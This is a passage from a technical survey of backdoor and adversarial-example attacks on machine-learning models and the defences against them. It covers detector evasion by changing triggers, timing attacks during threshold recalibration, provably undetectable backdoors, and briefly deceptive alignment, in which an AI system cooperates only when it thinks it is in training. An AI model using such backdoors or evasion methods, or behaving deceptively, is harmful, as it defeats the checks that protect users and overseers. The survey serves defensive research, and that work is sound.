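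The comparison has other limits. *TMT* describes it as post hoc, and it covers seven new tasks in one simulated environment, with baselines mostly designed for other purposes. The detector also did well on GoBA in two other robot-control models, catching 87.7% and 83.3% of attacked rollouts with false positive rates below 1%. When it was fitted on two tasks on a real robot arm and tested on two others, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms in 60 harmless rollouts. But zero false alarms in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and RND also caught every attack with no false alarms. In simulation, RND had caught only 0.6% of GoBA rollouts on new tasks, so the real tasks may have been too similar to each other to be a hard test.

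### Shift in the images used to inspect a model

Model detectors judge a network before deployment, but they too can mistake a difference in the data for a backdoor. DistScan, a method from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, inspects models that locate and label the objects in a picture. Such a model first generates many overlapping candidate boxes, each with a label, and then removes duplicates. DistScan works on the candidates:

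1. Run the model on clean images and count the candidates for each class, ignoring those with very low confidence.
2. Turn the counts into shares, and compare these with each class's share of the objects in the training data.
3. Measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

The method relies on the observation that the candidates from a model without a backdoor roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data, while a backdoored model's candidates deviate from them even on images without a trigger. But the candidates also depend on the clean images used for the test. If those images contain many more cars than the training data did, a model without a backdoor will propose more cars and look suspicious.

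To control for this, DistScan builds test images to suit the type of model. YOLOv5 learned to label objects from whole pictures, so it gets randomly chosen whole pictures. Faster R-CNN learned to label objects from small regions, so it gets same-sized crops of single objects, ten from each class.

On the PASCAL VOC benchmark, DistScan classified 96.3% of Faster R-CNN models correctly with the crops and 67.6% with random whole pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Using whole pictures with equal numbers of objects from each class left accuracy at 67.6%. For YOLOv5, whole pictures gave 100% and crops gave 88.9%. Matching the form of the training images evidently mattered more than balancing the classes.

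These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because each threshold was chosen to give the best accuracy on the models being tested. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was between 0.91 and 1 in the main tests and averaged 0.87 in further tests with other attacks and architectures. The defender also needs to know the class frequencies of the training data, which may have to come from the supplier.

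### A trigger that changes after training

An attacker can also cause a shift. In most backdoor tests, the trigger used after training is the same as the one in the poisoned training data, or comes from the same generator. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that poisons the training data with one trigger, called the anchor, and then uses a family of related triggers that were not in the training data.

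The attacker doesn't know the victim's model and works with a separate dataset and a substitute model. The attacker first finds an anchor that places triggered images close together in the latent space, well inside the region of the target label, then generates variants of the anchor and keeps those whose representations stay near the anchor's.

"Near" has a precise meaning here. Let γ be the target label's lead over the next label at the centre of the anchor's representations. If no label's score can change by more than L per unit of distance, the lead can shrink by at most 2L per unit. It therefore survives anywhere within a distance γ/2L of the centre. Let ρ be the distance from the anchor's centre to the variant's centre, plus the radius that contains most of the variant's representations. The variant will work on most images if

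2Lρ / γ < 1

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The attacker can check it only on the substitute model, so success also depends on that model being similar enough to the target model.

In the experiments, with 1% of the training data poisoned, the unseen triggers had an average attack success rate of at least 92.9% across five datasets and five architectures, never more than 3.5 percentage points below the anchor trigger's. In the default CIFAR-10 test, the anchor succeeded on 99.5% of images and the unseen family on 97.1%. Random variants from the same range succeeded on 75.0%, or 93.5% if the attacker kept only those with representations close to the anchor's. Variants from outside the range succeeded on 10.1%, about the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

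A defender who recovers and blocks one trigger would therefore leave many others usable. This could also affect TMT, which chooses its layer from a single incident, if the attacker later switched triggers.

Existing detectors did badly against Lilith. Beatrix and two detectors that check whether predictions stay consistent performed close to chance, and STRIP's entropies for clean and triggered images overlapped heavily. These results don't separate the effect of changing the trigger from the effect of choosing a well-hidden anchor, so the change may not be why the detectors failed. Defences that reshape the model's representations reduced the attack success rate more than those that clean each input, but they often lowered accuracy more as well.

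### Recalibrating on live data

A defender can replace an outdated threshold with one set on recent inputs. This restores the false positive rate if those inputs are harmless and representative. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) fits its detector of adversarial examples on one set of data and sets the threshold on a separate set of harmless data, so a defender can reset the threshold on recent inputs without refitting the detector.

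Recalibration doesn't restore a broken ranking, so the defender has to refit the score itself. *TMT* suggests that refitting can help a lot, since RND caught 99.2% of BadVLA rollouts when it had learned from every task and 1.4% when it hadn't. But the defender then needs harmless rollouts on each new task, perhaps from supervised trial runs, before the detector can protect it.

Defenders can also decide in advance which shifts to tolerate. *USAD* (2026), which judges batches of images, uses CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, as an example of an acceptable change. It raises the threshold until the detector flags only 1%, 3% or 5% of these harmless batches, then measures how many batches of PGD attacks the detector still catches. This shows how much tolerating the shift weakens detection, but it only covers shifts for which the defender already has data.

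Live inputs are the most representative data available, but some of them may be attacks. When alarms increase, the defender can't tell from the alarm rate alone whether normal inputs have shifted or attacks have arrived. In the example with normal distributions, alarms rose from 1% to about 9% of inputs when normal scores rose by 1. The same increase would occur without any shift if attacks made up 8.7% of the traffic. Raising the threshold would be reasonable if normal inputs had shifted, but would help the attacker if the extra alarms came from attacks.

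Suppose normal scores really have risen by 1, and the defender sets the new threshold to flag 1% of all live inputs. If none of those inputs are attacks, the detection rate is 75%, as before. If 1% are attacks, it drops to 63%, and if 5% are attacks, it drops to 20%. In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks and the threshold flags a share α of all inputs, the detection rate can't exceed α/π, which it reaches only if every flagged input is an attack.

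When attacks are as rare as 1 in 10,000, they hardly move the threshold. But an attacker who knows when the defender recalibrates can send many attacks at that time to raise the threshold, so that later attacks are more likely to go undetected. To make up 5% of a day's inputs in the million-input service, the attacker would have to send about 50,000 attacks. If the defender recalibrates on only the first 1,000 inputs of the day, about 50 would be enough.

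Discarding flagged inputs before recalibrating creates a different problem, because the false positive rate rises with each update even when there are no attacks. The first threshold removes the top 1% of scores, so a new threshold that flags 1% of the rest would flag 1.99% of the full traffic. If the defender repeats this on fresh inputs each day, the false positive rate reaches about 10.5% after ten updates. Over time, the detector comes to flag all but the most typical inputs.

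The defender therefore needs some information that doesn't come from the detector. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) gets it from a human expert. The defence compares the suspect model's label with that of a second classifier trained on clean data. In the online version, which works only with an expert, the expert correctly labels the inputs flagged in the first 20% of a test, and the second classifier is then retrained on them together with the clean data. For a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses, this raised accuracy on clean images from 84.3% to 88.7% on the remaining 80% of the test and lowered the attack success rate from 0.21% to 0.07%.

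An expert can't review 92,000 false alarms a day, but a few hundred randomly chosen live inputs are enough to set a threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The expert only has to label these inputs correctly, not spot hidden triggers, because the defender can then discard the pictures that the model gets wrong, as with contaminated reference data. Some of the discarded pictures will be unusual inputs on which the model made ordinary errors, so the new threshold could still be slightly too low.

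## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Experiments can show that a particular detector fails, but a better one might still succeed. A few theorems cover whole families of detectors, including ones that nobody has built yet. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the attacker, the defender and the model, which determine how well it applies to real systems.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

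Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a defender who can detect changes up to a given size can also classify correctly despite changes up to half that size. Detection may seem easier than this because a defender can flag an altered picture of a cat without working out that it shows a cat.

The theorem concerns detectors, defined here as classifiers that can reject an input instead of labelling it. A detector is robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for each input within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. The requirement to label x correctly rules out a detector that rejects everything.

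Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε on some share of images. Then there is an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. Given a query q, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on q. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects q, search all inputs within ε/2 of q for one that it doesn't reject, and output the label it gives there.
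3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an image x on which the detector is robust, and suppose the attacker has moved it to q, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels q, the label must be y, because q is within ε of x. If it rejects q, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of q and the detector labels x. The search may find some other point z first, but then

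d(x, z) ≤ d(x, q) + d(q, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

and y is the only label the detector ever gives within ε of x. The classifier therefore outputs y in every case.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what arrived.

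The theorem's converse also holds. A defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector for distance ε that rejects any query within ε/2 of a point with a different label. If this detector accepted a wrong label for q, the point halfway between x and q would also have the wrong label. That point is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier's robustness rules this out.

Neither construction is practical. With ε at 8/255, step 2 has to consider changes of up to four brightness levels in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which gives up to nine options per value, or about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. A gradient search tries very few of these and is not guaranteed to find one that the detector accepts, because the detector is a neural network. An efficient robust detector could therefore exist even if no efficient robust classifier did.

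Tramèr considers this unlikely to help in practice. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing time. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training (training on attacked images) can already produce classifiers that label every training image correctly under attack but do noticeably worse on new images.

### What published detectors implied

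The theorem gives a way to check whether a published result is plausible. Tramèr estimated each detector's robust accuracy as at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate)

and compared it with the best robust classifier of the time at half the distance. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 where the best classifier had 59%. A detector by Miller and colleagues (2019) implied 75% where the best classifier had 30%.

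Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or their tests were too weak. Tramèr thinks weak tests are more likely, because most of the developers had not tried adaptive attacks. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) did try them, and reported catching at least 95% of attacks that changed images of handwritten digits by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9. But 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes this large can often submit a real picture of another digit, and there is no reason for a detector to flag a real picture.

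A detector can also pass this check and still be weak. Adaptive attacks had already defeated one of the two detectors that passed, the one based on random noise.

Proven robustness figures fit the factor of two well. On CIFAR-10, the best provable classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of size 4/255, and the best provable detector had 37% at 8/255.

Detection depends on an attack leaving a visible trace. By this theorem, a detector that reliably found such a trace for every small change would also solve robust classification, given unlimited computing time. But the theorem concerns the worst change within ε, so a detector may still catch the attacks that people actually use. The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed.

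Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a similar result for poisoned training data in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists the backdoor is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples. A training method that resists backdoors without a filtering step would therefore be filtering indirectly. Manoj and Blum also proved that, for simple models with spare capacity, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not grow with the clean dataset.

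### When a trigger is just another feature

Anyone who filters training data for backdoors has to tell triggers from ordinary features. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this can't be done from the data alone.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the prediction of a model trained on the altered dataset towards "cat". But someone could have produced much the same dataset innocently, by photographing cats in hats. If the two datasets were identical, any detector that used only the data would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

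An attacker may not need to alter the training data to plant a trigger. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet images label it "tennis ball". Other researchers found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

This argument rests on examples rather than a formal theorem, but it is hard to refute. It implies that a detector of poisoned data needs some assumption about natural data or about the attack, such as the premise that the attack is of a known kind.

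Khaddaj and colleagues chose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have a given feature, when exactly k other training examples have it too. The output here measures how clearly the model favours the label in the training data. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. For a backdoor to work, g must be low when k is zero and high once all the poisoned examples are present, so s must be large somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

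The assumption leads to a detector:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data, and estimate for each pair of examples how much including one raises the output on the other.
2. Search for the group of examples that support one another most strongly.
3. Remove the examples that appear most often in such groups, and train a new model on the rest.

If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group in step 2 is exactly the set of poisoned examples. But finding that group is NP-hard, so the method uses an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

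Khaddaj and colleagues tested the defence on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, within one percentage point of the accuracy on clean images. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points and required training 100,000 models for each attack.

In one case, with 5% of the data poisoned, the assumption failed at first. Each model was trained on half of the dataset, which contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues could see the failure only because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know. The method also removes a fixed share of the data (usually 10%) whether or not there was an attack, so it can clean a dataset but doesn't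 show whether anyone tampered with it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model has more options than one who can only poison data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a trainer who delivers a model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can flip the label of any input by changing it slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one. The paper's two main theorems differ in what the defender can see.

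- **Queries only.** Suppose that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on this. Then every training procedure has a backdoored version that a defender can't detect by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone to make new ones.
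- **Full access.** Suppose that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers also assumes. Then undetectable backdoors exist for random Fourier features, a method of training networks with one hidden layer. The defender may inspect every weight and all the training data and still can't efficiently tell the two kinds of network apart.

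They proved a similar full-access result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

These theorems connect backdoors with adversarial examples. If a training procedure produces perfectly robust classifiers, which have no adversarial examples, its backdoored version produces classifiers that look the same to the defender but have an adversarial example near every input. When the defender can only query the model, this holds for any robust training procedure. A query-based test that never certifies a vulnerable model must therefore reject nearly all robust models too.

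The full-access theorem contradicts the premise behind detectors that inspect a model, which is that a backdoor leaves a visible trace. Clean reference data doesn't help, because the defender in the theorem already has all the training data. For example, spectral signatures could expose the theorem's backdoor only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The full-access results cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks under three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoored and honest models are then so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing time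 could hardly tell them apart. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. People without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides, so the key gives the trainer little advantage.

The attacker in these theorems also does more than poison data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor can't have this kind of secrecy if the secret rule affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments with four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

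This narrows the scope of the 2022 theorems but doesn't give the defender a detector. The defender needs correctly marked examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko notes that reconstructing a rule is a different task from finding out that a backdoor exists.

### When defence is possible

The undetectability theorems ask the defender to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. An input detector has an advantage here, because the attacker has to submit the trigger to use it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game about a class of functions F, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

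1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole suspect function and draw more inputs labelled by it. The random choice in step 2 is essential because, if the attacker could pick the trigger before choosing f, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

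With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points its functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d is 3. This chance is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence therefore works well when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

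The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the output for the query. Since f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the sample has at least a 4 in 5 chance of containing no altered inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's output for the query. If ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the strategy works only if that is enough to learn the function.

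This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, but that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically any program of reasonable length. The second result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so securely that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. The attacker can then change the answer on a single input, and an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing.

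Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits and gives its answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that comes after k questions receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the honest tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. Every input that gives the same answers to those a + b questions is also affected, so

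2^−(a+b) ≤ ε

If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, a and b must add up to at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger is random relative to the honest tree, so a is almost certainly below 20, and b must then be above 20. The defender can therefore flag any query that reaches depth 20, without drawing any other inputs.

These results show that a defender can sometimes do without two of the four premises: knowing what kind of trigger to expect, and having correctly labelled reference data. The suspect function provides the labels instead. But the extra inputs still have to come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use.

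The theorems leave open whether large neural networks can be efficiently defended. The VC dimension of such a network is typically in the millions or higher, and nobody has shown that these networks are efficiently defendable. Real attackers also choose their triggers, often picking something that normal inputs never contain. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar problem for their main interest, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. Such behaviour would be like a backdoor that arose in training, with no random choice of trigger to help the defender.

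### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

Their simplest case is a model that predicts a number, where the true rule is close to linear. To get an answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the model on them, fits a straight line to the two outputs and extends it to x*. The defender never runs the model on x* itself. Suppose the true rule is y = 3x + 2 and the attacker has made the model return −100 at x = 0. The model still gives 14 at x = 4 and 20 at x = 6, and the line through these values gives the correct answer, 2, at x = 0.

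The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, so its values at both points are probably accurate. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median to remove the effect of an occasional bad value. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, n, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of labelled examples at least proportional to n.

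The method needs a very accurate model, because extending a line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one, the model has to be accurate to within δ/20n on nearly all inputs. The method also works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster. For some functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees, a different method produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time.

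The result is guaranteed to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. This guarantee needs no assumption about the trigger or the trace it leaves, so it avoids the first two premises. It instead needs an assumption about the true relation between inputs and labels, which the attacker doesn't control. The defender also has to confirm that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a modest number of labelled examples.

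Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved a related result that covers both adversarial examples and backdoors. If the defender averages the model's outputs over random points near the query, a small change to the query cannot change the average much, however malicious the model is. But this protects only against changes much smaller than the averaging distance, and a larger distance makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the model can make it wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the average is wrong too. Their method avoids this by querying the model at points far from the input.

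Neither approach is ready to protect an image classifier against an arbitrary backdoor, because no simple formula links pixels to labels. The line method also requires inputs to be spread evenly over a known region, and photographs are not distributed that way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in real systems.

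## Training or repairing one model to resist both attacks

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues could remove a backdoor without finding it, but only from models of fairly simple functions. Researchers have tried to do something similar for image classifiers, either by training a model from the start to resist both attacks or by repairing a finished one with further training. Such a model doesn't flag inputs as attacks, so there are no false positives, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

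Papers in this field use "unified" in several senses. UNICORN is a single search procedure for many kinds of trigger, and DUP combines detecting backdoors with removing them, but neither is designed for adversarial examples. This section covers defences meant to work against both attacks.

### Where adversarial examples land on a backdoored model

Researchers normally make adversarial examples for clean models, but Niu and colleagues made them for backdoored ones and based their defence on the results. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. On a clean model, the adversarial examples were spread almost evenly over the classes, which would put about 11% in each of the nine wrong ones. On a model with a backdoor for class 0, more than 40% ended up in class 0. The same happened for every backdoor target class they chose, and with other triggers,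 datasets and ways of making adversarial examples.

Niu and colleagues also compared activations just before the final layer. On CIFAR-10, a backdoored model's adversarial examples were on average 0.75 to 0.97 from triggered images, depending on the backdoor, and 1.60 to 2.64 from a clean model's adversarial examples. They suggest that a backdoor creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that the search for an adversarial example finds the same neurons. But activations this late in the network largely determine the label, so any two images that the model labels "ship" should be fairly close together. A better comparison would be the distance to ordinary images of the target class, which lie in the same region in Niu and colleagues' plots.

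They also prove a version of the claim for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern P added to n training images. Under certain assumptions about the margin and the size of the change, the share of the adversarial change r that points along P is at least

(√2 − 1)a / √((√2 − 1)²a² + (a + b)²)

where a = n|P|², and b is a positive term that shrinks as the classes become easier to separate. Niu and colleagues conclude that r is very similar to the trigger. However, this bound can never exceed 0.38, which it approaches when a is large. An angle of 67 degrees between r and P would satisfy it. That is still far from chance, since a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would have a share of about 0.02.

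If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender can use them in place of the unknown trigger. The defender makes adversarial examples from clean images, labels them correctly, and briefly trains the model on them. This should break the link between the trigger and the target label. Niu and colleagues call the simplest version adversarial fine-tuning. It uses clean images equal to 5% of the training set and ends with some training on the unaltered images to restore accuracy.

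The baseline for this idea is fine-tuning on the clean images alone, which reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from about 100% to between 4% and 13%. Fine-tuning with adversarial examples reduced it to about 1%. The difference was much larger on ten classes of ImageNet, where the BadNets attack succeeded 95.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% of the time after adversarial fine-tuning.

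The method also works for all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger makes the model label inputs from each class y as the next class, y + 1. Niu and colleagues found that the model tends to label adversarial examples from each class as that class's target. Because the targets differ between classes, a defender who only counted labels over the whole dataset would probably notice nothing. The repair doesn't require knowing the target, because every adversarial example is given its correct label. On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning reduced the success rate of five all-to-all backdoors from between 84% and 94% to 1% or less, while Neural Cleanse did not reduce it at all.

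### Progressive Unified Defense

Adversarial fine-tuning still needs clean data. Niu and colleagues' full method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), can use an extra dataset that contains some poisoned images. It extends Progressive Backdoor Erasing, which Mu, Niu and colleagues developed to defend against backdoor attacks only.

PUD keeps two models. The student is the backdoored model, which the method gradually repairs, and the teacher is a running average of the students so far. Before the first round, SPECTRE, the data filter based on robust statistics, removes the images it finds suspicious. Each round then has five steps:

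1. Make an adversarial example from every remaining image, and train the student to give it the image's original label and to agree with the teacher.
2. Train the student on the unaltered images to restore its accuracy.
3. Update the teacher's weights to αη + (1 − α)θ, where η is the old teacher and θ the new student. The value of α is 0.99 at first and 0.999 later, so the teacher changes slowly.
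4. Show each image to the original backdoored model and to the teacher, and compare their outputs. Remove the images on which they disagree most, then run SPECTRE again.
5. Make the student unlearn the removed images by training it to raise its loss on them, with a penalty that stops the weights from moving too far.

Step 4 compares the two models by taking the cosine between their output scores. Suppose there are two classes, and the backdoored model gives a harmless image scores of (5, 1) while the teacher gives it (4, 1). The cosine is 0.999. For a poisoned image, the backdoored model might give (5, 1) because of the trigger, and the teacher (1, 5) because it has started to ignore the trigger. The cosine is then 0.38. As the model improves, it gets better at finding poisoned images, and the cleaner data improves the model further.

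The extra dataset was a random 10% of the poisoned training set. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with one target class for each backdoor:

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 1.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| Blend | 100.0% | 0.6% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| SIG | 99.0% | 0.3% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| Input-aware | 99.2% | 0.5% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
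| WaNet | 99.5% | 0.8% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

After the repair, the same five attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on traffic signs and at most 1.5% on ten ImageNet classes. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 4.9 percentage points, for BadNets on ImageNet.

For adversarial examples, Niu and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when PGD attacks them. They compared PUD with adversarial training from scratch:

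| Dataset | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, PUD | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 92.3% | 77.5% | 76.1% |
| Traffic signs | 92.2% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 94.3% | 94.5% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

PUD is about as robust as adversarial training here and more accurate on clean images. But the absolute figures are hard to interpret, because Niu and colleagues don't say how much PGD could change each image. The changes were probably small, because Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured a robust accuracy of only 45.3% for an adversarially trained network of similar design on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. When Niu and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model with a Blend backdoor in another experiment, PUD's robust accuracy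 was 59.4% instead of 76.1%, a difference they don't explain.

That experiment also shows what each part of PUD contributes. Adding the unlearning step to the older method reduced Blend's success rate from 1.15% to 0.48% but changed robust accuracy only from 50.64% to 50.67%. Adding SPECTRE raised robust accuracy to 61.1% and barely affected the backdoor. So the two kinds of protection come partly from different components. Erasing a backdoor can't by itself make a model robust to adversarial examples, since a normally trained model has no planted backdoor and its robust accuracy is still close to zero. The robustness comes from continued training on adversarial examples, which also removes backdoors.

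PUD relaxes the need for clean reference data, but it still needs images from much the same source as the training set. It also relies on SPECTRE, which removed none of the mislabelled images in Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Patch attack. Step 4 might compensate for this because it uses a different signal. Of 5,000 images poisoned by AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation, SPECTRE alone found 2,740 and PUD found 4,988. But Niu and colleagues did not test PUD against backdoor or adversarial-example attackers who knew about it.

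### Adversarial training on poisoned data

If training on adversarial examples removes a backdoor from a finished model, one might expect adversarial training to stop the backdoor from forming. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ max L(x′, y; θ)

where the sum runs over the training examples (x, y), and the maximum is over all x′ that the attacker could make from x. The trainer has to decide in advance which changes to allow.

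Published results seem to conflict on how adversarial training affects backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that backdoors succeeded more often after adversarial training. According to Zhao and Wressnegger's summary, Neural Cleanse could easily reconstruct even complex triggers from the adversarially trained model, which it couldn't do for a normally trained one. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness as the general finding of several studies. Manoj and Blum, however, found that adversarial training reduced the success rate of a backdoor on handwritten digits from 100% to at most 6%, even with 30% of the training set poisoned.

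The main difference is whether the changes allowed in training could add or remove the trigger. Manoj and Blum's trigger was an "X" in the corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range, and their training allowed changes of the same size. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a 3 and puts the result in the training set with the label 0. The model has to label this picture as 3, because it is an allowed change to a 3, and also as 0, because that is its label in the training set. It can't do both, so either it ignores the poisoned example or its training error stays high.

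The defender can watch for that error. In Manoj and Blum's trials with the target label 0, the error on attacked training images rose from 9% with clean data to 41% when 30% of the data was poisoned. They proved that, with enough data and the right set of allowed changes, a learner can always either learn a model that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. The proof assumes that the learner can find the weights that minimise the error under attack, which nobody knows how to guarantee for a neural network.

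A BadNets patch on a colour photograph, by contrast, may turn a few pixels from black to white, while adversarial training typically allows each pixel to change by only 8/255. No allowed change turns a clean image into a triggered one, so the clean image's label doesn't conflict with the target label. The model learns to give the target label to the triggered image and all images close to it. Adversarial training also discourages the model from using faint patterns, which makes a bold patch relatively more useful for predicting the label.

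Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the kind and the size of the allowed changes. Besides changes to pixel values, they used spatial ones, which shift the positions of pixels slightly. Their results and Manoj and Blum's fit together:

| Trigger | Changes allowed in training | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, adversarial training |
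|---|---|---|---|
| Faint "X" on digits | Up to 0.3 per pixel | 100% | At most 6% |
| BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | Up to 12/255 per pixel | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | Small spatial shifts | 100% | 3% |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | Up to 4/255 per pixel | 98% | 5% |

For the patch, attack success rose with the size of the pixel changes up to 12/255, as Weng, Lee and Wu had found, but fell to nearly zero at 16/255, where the model's clean accuracy was only about 70%. The digits allowed much larger changes because they are nearly black and white, so a model can still recognise them after large changes in brightness. Spatial shifts easily distort a small patch but didn't work well against Blend, which covers the whole picture.

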